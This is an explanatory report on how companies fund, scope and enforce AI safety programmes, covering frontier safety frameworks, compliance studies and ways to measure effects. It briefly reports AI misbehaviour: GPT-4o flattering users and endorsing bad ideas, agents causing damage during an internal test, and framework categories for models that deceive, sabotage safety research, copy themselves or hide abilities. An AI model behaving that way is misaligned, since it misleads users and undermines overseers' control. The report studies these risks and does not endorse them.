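Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. This stops a developer from relabelling ordinary training as safety work, but it leaves some real safety work uncounted. A developer could also try to cheat by running capability research on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen estimate that a thorough audit could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors.

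That is accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, which is the proposal's purpose. But an error of 6% of all compute would be bigger than Anthropic's whole estimated share for safety research. To check the safety share, an auditor would need to look at individual projects. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time if 5% of that compute were mislabelled, and almost certainly if 20% were.

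To work out why a company spends the money, outsiders would need several years of figures that cover staff and other costs as well as compute, broken down by purpose and by the department that pays. They could then compare the timing of spending changes with outside events. A rise in security spending in the months after July 2026 would suggest that fear was the motive, while a rise in documentation spending that began before an EU deadline and stopped once the EU postponed it would suggest that rules were. Safety research that kept its share of spending through a year of falling revenue, with no law requiring it, would be good evidence of conviction.

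Deployers could provide most of this information without logging any chips. The hypothetical insurer would only need to define safety and security spending the same way each year, include the adjusters' time as well as the software, and record which department paid. A regulator that already examines its AI records could ask for the figures at the same time.

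## How the scope of a programme is set

Even a well-funded programme does nothing about harms it doesn't cover. A programme's scope usually grows out of existing legal duties, customers' contracts, past incidents, the interests of the department in charge and what staff can measure. Few companies set it by working through a complete list of what could go wrong.

### A bank's customer service agent

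Suppose a bank introduces an agent that answers customers' questions and refunds fees of up to $200. Staff think of five ways it could do harm:

- It could reveal one customer's account details to another.
- It could refund the wrong amount.
- It could refuse more refunds to customers who write in poor English.
- Lonely or anxious customers could come to depend on it, messaging it all night or letting it make every decision about their money.
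- A fraudster could get it to write a convincing payment confirmation, then use that to cheat a seller who banks elsewhere.

The bank's lawyers start with its legal obligations. Data protection rules cover leaks, and payment rules and the account contract cover most refunds. Discrimination law clearly applies to loans but less clearly to a refunded account fee. The IBM Institute for Business Value mentions a Berlin bank that paid a €300,000 fine for using AI to reject a credit application without the transparency the GDPR requires. A lawyer who reads about that case will want the programme to cover explanations of credit decisions, but the case gives no new reason to consider lonely customers.

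The bank also handles payments for large retailers, whose contracts require it to report data breaches within a day. No contract mentions dependence, and the cheated seller has no contract with the bank.

After an incident, a company may quickly add a harm to the list its programme covers. Deng and colleagues found that in early studies, developers who tested for fairness usually did so after a public incident or because one colleague pushed for it. In more recent studies, some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report. These databases can miss harms to people who don't know an AI agent was involved, such as a seller who doesn't know that a bank's agent wrote a confirmation.

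At one bank, the customer service department runs the programme and judges the agent by how many queries it resolves and how often customers come back. A customer who sends forty messages a night would therefore count as a success.

The list narrows further because some harms are hard to measure. Overpaid refunds show up in the bank's accounts, but the bank learns of an underpayment only if the customer notices and complains. To test for unfair treatment by ethnicity, the bank needs data it may not have. US law generally stops lenders from asking about race outside the mortgage market, so analysts have to estimate it from names and addresses. There is no agreed measure of dependence.

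Suppose that for each harm, a control costing $300,000 a year would halve the losses.

| Invented yearly figures ($ thousand) | Losses to everyone | Part the bank pays | Bank's net gain from the control | Net gain counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 3,000 | 2,400 | +900 | +1,200 |
| Wrong refunds | 1,000 | 800 | +100 | +200 |
| Unfair treatment | 1,500 | 500 | −50 | +450 |
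| Customer dependence | 1,000 | 50 | −275 | +200 |
| Harm to non-customers | 2,000 | 100 | −250 | +700 |

All five controls are worth buying if we count everyone's losses, but only the first two save the bank more than they cost. The control for unfair treatment comes close, and it would gain the bank $50,000 a year if a regulator started examining refund decisions and raised the bank's part of the losses from $500,000 to $700,000. The controls for the other two harms cost the bank far more than they save it, and the estimate of the bank's losses from dependence may even be too high, since customers who rely on the agent might buy more of the bank's products. A bank that considers only its own costs will therefore probably leave out dependence and harm to non-customers.

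### What companies cover in practice

Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that Deng and colleagues compared, which is consistent with the top of this table. Surveys from 2022 and 2023 also put fairness and transparency near the top, while two from 2024 and 2025 put them below concerns such as reliability, safety and accountability. Differences between the samples may explain this disagreement.

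In the 2022 survey, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues also questioned a representative sample of Americans, who gave transparency, accountability and privacy more weight than practitioners did. A programme that reflects its staff's priorities may therefore cover different harms from those its customers would choose.

Customers can also widen a programme's scope, as they did with explainability, but they are rarely the only influence. In one study from the same review, German practitioners said their formal explainability requirements came from regulation, clients, risk management and their companies' own ethics policies.

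A programme also can't cover AI systems that the company doesn't know about. In August 2025, the standards body BSI polled more than 850 business leaders in seven countries (*Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep*, 2025). Only 24% said their company monitored employees' use of AI tools, 22% said it restricted unauthorised ones, and 30% said it had a formal process for assessing where AI might introduce new vulnerabilities.

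BSI sells certification against a standard for managing AI, so it benefits if companies worry about such gaps. The trends it reports are also hard to believe. Between February and August, the share of companies with formal processes to control AI use rose from 15% to 47%, while the share that included AI risks in their wider compliance duties fell from 60% to 49%. The two polls covered different sets of countries, which may explain part of these swings.

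BSI also found differences between sectors, based on the wording of 123 multinationals' annual reports rather than the poll. Financial companies gave AI risk and security 25% more emphasis than the next sector, construction and property. Technology and transport companies gave it much less. Strict regulation could explain the emphasis among banks, but so could the fact that they hold money and data that criminals want. Emphasis in an annual report also doesn't show what a programme covers.

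The AI Company Data Initiative has the largest set of company disclosures on responsible AI. Its first report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Some 72% reported no impact assessment of their AI. At most 11% reported assessing its effect on the environment, and at most 7% its effect on human rights.

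These last two kinds of assessment are the most likely to detect harm to people who aren't customers, so their rarity is consistent with the bottom of the bank's table. However, companies may do more than they publish. Of the 13% that said they followed a formal AI governance framework, 53% named the EU's AI Act, which is another sign that law influences what companies cover.

Impact assessments were also less common than stated principles in the survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value. A principle such as fairness applies on paper to every system, whereas an impact assessment requires someone to ask whom a particular system could harm. Only 29% of companies had a formal way of adjusting their approach to ethics when outside circumstances changed, so some may still be governing agents with a list of harms they drew up for chatbots.

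### Capability thresholds

A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so it defines the scope of its frontier safety framework mainly by what the model can do. It picks a severe harm, describes the level of ability that would make that harm much more likely, and tests its models for that ability. This level is called a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

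One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at this level, Anthropic promises filters that resist jailbreaks, limits on access and protection against theft of the weights. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", is much harder to reach. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

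Thresholds suit sudden disasters better than slow harms. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. If a chatbot gradually made millions of people dependent on it, the harm would probably fail at least one of these tests. Developers deal with some of these slow harms outside their frameworks, for example through usage policies.

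### Three frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI with the wrong aims, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and AI with the wrong aims |
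| Who may change the text | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google itself |
| Effect of a rival's conduct | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under four conditions | The firmest promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | Google has said that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do |

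Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the US government's order to withdraw two of its models concerned their ability to find flaws in software. Anthropic may still restrict such uses under other policies.

No outsider has to approve a change to any of the three texts. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to an outside check, because it appoints most of the board that approves changes. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's new governance section "thin" and finds limited external accountability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies and found that all had rules for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

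OpenAI's clause on rivals attracted the most attention when it appeared, for example in the article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The clause lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions for doing so. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

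For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic commits to delays in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match those measures.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is where competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but doesn't promise to. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks rivals already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

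A company can also slow down without having firmly promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### OpenAI's revisions

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion and added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus more sharply on specific risks and strengthen its requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

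When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model above that level, so dropping the category removed a possible obstacle to future releases. But OpenAI also had a reasonable argument for the change, because the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses the model and for what.

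Critics disagreed about the revision as a whole. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the revision's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that the text doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. It concludes that without this, the text "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four. OpenAI (2026) published the document to explain how its practices fit that code and Californian law, and says its voluntary framework remains the foundation of its approach. But harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the risk the company had dropped, appears in a document it wrote to meet outside rules.

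Google added harmful manipulation to its voluntary framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the addition as building on its own research, so the code may have had little influence on the decision.

OpenAI next widened its monitoring after an accident, the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, it had concentrated on monitoring internal use of its leading models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The test that went wrong was outside that scope. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models.

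OpenAI also said it needed to go beyond its existing framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any leading model continues reinforcement learning. Earlier frameworks had mostly concerned the risks of releasing a model, but the July agents caused their damage during an internal test.

### Anthropic's revisions

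In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it released the first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. This argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

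The February 2026 rewrite went much further, separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if others don't. It defends this with a version of the race argument, saying that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do leading safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

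The old promise already had an exception. A footnote in earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite made that exception the basis of the policy.

One person who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an original goal was to make developers work urgently on safety, since they couldn't go ahead without the required measures. Anthropic now hopes to keep up that pressure by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

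Later revisions concern the threshold for automated AI research. The promises to delay apply only to models beyond this threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. For example, if a measure of AI capability normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, and the measure would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

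In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall rate of progress speeds up. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the tools have doubled the rate compared with progress without them, but the threshold isn't met because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. A critic could reply that developers need stronger safeguards once AI does that much of the research, even if the overall pace stays the same.

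### Which explanation fits the coverage

Among companies that deploy AI, external rules best explain which risks a programme covers, and fear of losses explains it almost as well. Companies put privacy first where strong laws protect it, and few report assessing harm to people outside the company. But rules and fear of losses are hard to separate as explanations, because a law works partly by making a harm expensive. If a bank prevents data leaks, we can't tell whether it fears the fine, the loss of customers or the harm to the people whose details leak.

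Developers' frameworks are harder to explain by cost alone, because most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before any law required one. It may have done so because it believed in the danger, but it may also have wanted to look responsible or head off stricter laws. The clauses on rivals don't show the motive either, since a company that believes in the danger and one that only wants to keep its customers could both decide not to slow down alone.

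A bank's motives are easier to judge from how it handles the harms at the bottom of the table, such as customer dependence. If it measured customer dependence when no law, contract or recent scandal gave it a reason to, and cut back its use of the agent when the results were bad, it most likely acted out of conviction.

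## Whether the programmes change what companies do

A company can run a safety programme out of conviction, cover every harm it can think of, and still launch the same products on the same dates as it would have without one. A programme can have an effect at four levels, each harder to observe than the last.

| Level | At the invented home insurer | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The insurer has written rules for its claims agent | The text, if the company publishes it |
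| Staff follow the process | Analysts test the agent before launch | Little without an audit |
| A decision changes | The committee delays the launch because of the results | A few cases, mostly at large developers |
| Harm falls | Fewer customers get the wrong payment | Almost nothing |

An effect at one level doesn't guarantee an effect at the next. The analysts may find a fault and the committee may launch anyway, or the committee may delay the launch over a fault that would have hurt nobody.

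### What developers put on paper

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)).

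In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and it scores higher for saying "we will" than "we may".

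Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from what companies chose to promise.

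The texts were strongest on rules for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks. But seven got no marks for internal audit, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a reason to treat that result with caution. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

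### Whether developers keep their promises

The eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024 provide a broader test. They covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

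The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

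Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also hard to interpret, because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound got them for not making models that produce either.

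The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments. If so, companies would have done much of what they promised even without signing. The White House set up no way to check compliance, and nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed.

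Companies' own frameworks contain more specific promises, and anyone can check whether a company has published a particular document. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although the company had committed to sharing such results.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The model had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the safeguards were meant to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

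A Californian law makes such disputes matter more by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. But a court can't easily punish a company for breaking an ambiguous promise, and $1 million is a small sum for a company as large as OpenAI.

### The latest safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contains the most recent independent grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a company survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

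No company got better than a C− for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. In the previous edition, companies got only Ds and Fs in this category (Fortune, 2025). The improvement is small enough that a change in reviewers or evidence could explain it.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

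The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and some of the reviewers lead groups that advocate regulation, so they may grade strictly. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since Anthropic and OpenAI also took the top two places in the SaferAI and White House studies. But all three studies relied heavily on what companies publish, so they may have missed good practice at companies that publish little.

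The index, whose evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in, criticised OpenAI because the company's position on legislation didn't match its statements about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the AI law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told the magazine that the stricter law might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

### Everyday practice

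Studies of ordinary practitioners suggest that more companies now have a process to follow. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work was mostly improvised before 2023. Later studies describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, and teams that routinely test for fairness. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

Most of this evidence compares different people at different times. A researcher who looked for responsible AI specialists in 2019 would have found few, while one who looked in 2024 could have found enough for a whole study, even if most companies had hardly changed. One study in the review avoids this problem. The same 26 practitioners gave interviews in 2020 and 2023, and they said the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

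Researchers still report box-ticking. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that deadlines left time only for superficial tests of bias. A 2023 study found people running every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picking results to support the claim that their model was fair. Tests used this way could hardly have changed a decision.

In the 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 53% of executives said that the bodies governing AI ethics at their companies were not effective, although 59% said that their AI ethics work was showing results. 62% reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values. Although IBM presents this tension as a problem, some of it is a good sign, because a programme that never conflicts with business goals is probably not changing business decisions.

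For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked 950 senior US business leaders whether they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Of these, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could. Among companies still piloting AI, 7% were very confident, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Only one in five companies had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure. Recamara reports in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* that 52% of boards had set clear expectations for AI governance.

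Grant Thornton sells help that a worried executive might buy. Its survey also measures confidence rather than audit results. The invented insurer's head of claims might be confident because she has never looked for gaps, while a more careful colleague who has found three might not be. A company could also do the work and still fail an audit, for example if its analysts tested an agent properly but didn't keep the results.

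### Releases that companies delayed or reversed

Evidence that a programme changed a decision has to come from individual cases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. OpenAI retrained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even that version stayed below the company's "high" risk threshold, and OpenAI released the original model on 5 August.

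OpenAI's programme seems to have caused that delay, since no customer, lawsuit or government is known to have demanded it. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and a company can also cite safety to explain a delay caused by ordinary engineering problems.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and ChatGPT began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, after widespread complaints from users. It later admitted that some expert testers in its safety programme had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the launch. The company had gone ahead anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI then said that it would treat such concerns as a reason to block a launch.

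Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 make a similar allegation about the original GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), they claim the company ignored internal warnings that the model was dangerously flattering and manipulative.

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. Pressure from lawsuits and governments probably caused the change. Parents had been suing the company for a year, regulators were asking questions, and US senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

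Governments also played a large part in xAI's decision in January 2026 to restrict Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Users had been using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The role of government was even clearer in June, when an order made Anthropic withdraw two models.

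It is harder to tell why Anthropic decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models. No government is known to have ordered the pause, so the company's programme may have led to it. But Anthropic was also campaigning for a law to slow the whole industry, and the pause made that campaign more credible.

Most of these cases involve outside pressure, but it is probably less important than public cases suggest. Lawsuits produce court papers and government orders make the news, while a safety review that stops a product early may leave no public trace.

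### Safeguards that companies cut

Companies have also weakened their programmes when the programmes interfered with their plans. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Both explanations may be right, although automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

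xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025, but removed them from the final version in August. In between, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI also replaced a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them certain documents. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The timing suggests that xAI adjusted its policy to fit the model, but the company may simply have decided that its first thresholds were badly chosen.

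In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its small mission alignment team and moved the members to other jobs. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The team's work included explaining the company's mission to employees and the public, so closing it may not have affected any release. It was more serious when OpenAI lost its superalignment team in 2024, because that team did technical research.

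No customer, litigant or government is known to have demanded any of these cuts. Competition is the most likely cause of the shorter tests, and Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause development even if they continued. Programmes therefore seem least able to change a company's decisions when a rival is close behind.

### The lender that removed three inputs

The best-documented change at a deployer appears in IBM's 2025 report. After a loan-pricing review, a lender dropped three of a credit model's 165 inputs because they had no plausible link to repayment. The account comes from a senior leader at the firm, but it is specific enough to count as evidence of a changed decision.

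We can't tell whether any borrower was better off. Removing an input may change little if the remaining inputs carry the same information. Suppose one of the three inputs was the type of phone a borrower used, and it added $100 a year to the average loan cost in poorer neighbourhoods. If income, job history and address largely predict who owns which phone, the retrained model might still add $80.

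The review also let through inputs that do have such a link but still disadvantage one group. To find out whether the change reduced harm, the lender would have to compare the prices that similar borrowers from different groups paid before and after it. IBM doesn't report such a comparison.

### Why the effect on harm is unknown

Executives in IBM's survey estimated that AI ethics had improved incident prevention by about 20%. Nobody can observe a prevented incident, so the executives must have compared their experience with a guess about what would otherwise have happened.

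Careful companies are more likely to adopt programmes, so comparing companies with and without them doesn't show whether the programmes change what companies do. The UK government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials security scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may come from the controls, but an organisation that volunteers for a security check was probably more careful to begin with.

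Comparing a company with its own past can also mislead. Suppose an insurer averages eight serious AI failures a year, has twelve in a bad year, and sets up a programme in response. It will probably have closer to eight the next year even if the programme does nothing.

Better monitoring creates the opposite error, making an effective programme look harmful. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 100 mistakes a year and staff notice 30% of them, so the records show 30. If a programme cuts the mistakes to 70 but raises the share that staff notice to 80%, the records will show 56. The programme will appear to have nearly doubled the mistakes, although it prevented 30 a year.

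Public databases of AI incidents are incomplete because companies rarely report their own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that organisations define, classify and report incidents in different ways, so the recorded cases are hard to compare.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checked 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions from EU and US rules and guidance. Compliance with the EU's AI Act was 17 times higher when the company had detected the incident itself. This could mean that internal monitoring leads to a better response, but the paper warns about selection bias, and companies that find a problem and hide it don't appear in the data. A company that monitors its systems may also already meet part of the Act just by doing so.

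### What security and workplace research has found

Researchers have made more progress with data security, partly because laws force companies to report breaches. US states passed these laws in different years, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states before and after each law. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by only about 6%.

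Corey Angst and colleagues found in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), a study of US hospitals, that having more security tools did not by itself reduce breaches. The benefit depended on whether a hospital had built the tools into its work or adopted them largely for show. Adopting tools for show is an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

A popular measure may achieve little even when staff carry it out as intended. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of training against phishing (fraudulent emails) with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The failure rate among trained employees was only 1.7% lower than among untrained ones. A company could therefore train all its staff and pass an audit, yet remain almost as vulnerable to phishing.

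Inspections have a better record. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with similar ones it hadn't picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries. Because the agency picked at random, the difference can't be due to safer companies volunteering.

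These results apply best to companies that deploy AI. An insurer's AI agent makes frequent mistakes that an inspector can count and check, like injuries in a factory. The results apply less well when the technology changes quickly. A factory may keep the same machines for ten years, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent in a few months, and controls that worked with the old model may fail with the new one. The studies provide little evidence about rare catastrophes.

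### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers could measure the effect of AI programmes by following many companies that adopt them in different years. The companies that haven't adopted one yet show what would have happened anyway. The estimated effect is

(change at adopters) − (change at companies that have not yet adopted)

Suppose companies that adopt a programme in 2027 go from ten serious mistakes per 1,000 agent decisions to seven by 2028. Over the same period, companies that won't adopt one until 2029 go from nine to eight, perhaps because the models improved. The first group's rate fell by three and the second's by one, so the programme's estimated effect is two fewer serious mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

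The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the programme. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but companies that adopt after a bad year would still distort the result. It would help to study companies whose adoption dates were set by someone else. For example, a large bank might require every supplier to have a programme when its contract comes up for renewal. Renewal dates depend on when each contract began, not on how many mistakes the supplier made that year.

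Researchers should also avoid using companies that already have a programme as the comparison group. If those companies are still improving by one mistake per 1,000 decisions each year because of their programmes, the comparison would understate a new adopter's gain by that amount.

To avoid relying on companies' own monitoring, the researchers would take a random sample of each agent's decisions every year and have experts judge them by the same definitions. For an insurer, that might mean 500 closed claims. The sample would include mistakes that no customer noticed, and a better monitoring system wouldn't raise the number of mistakes counted. Researchers should also record how much of the process staff carried out, so that they can tell a programme that doesn't work from one that staff didn't follow.

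Measuring whether programmes prevent rare failures takes far more data. If one company in ten has a serious AI breach each year and a programme would cut that rate by 30%, researchers would need about 1,500 company-years with a programme and as many without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator or a group of insurers could collect that much data, but a single university team probably couldn't.

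For the developers of leading models, no sample will ever be large enough to show whether programmes prevent catastrophes, but researchers could still measure whether they change decisions. An auditor would need a record of every planned release, including what the tests found, what the safety staff recommended and what the company did. The auditor could then calculate how often a bad result led to a delay, restriction or cancelled launch. The record should start early in development, because engineers who expect a strict test may fix a problem before anyone has to stop the launch.
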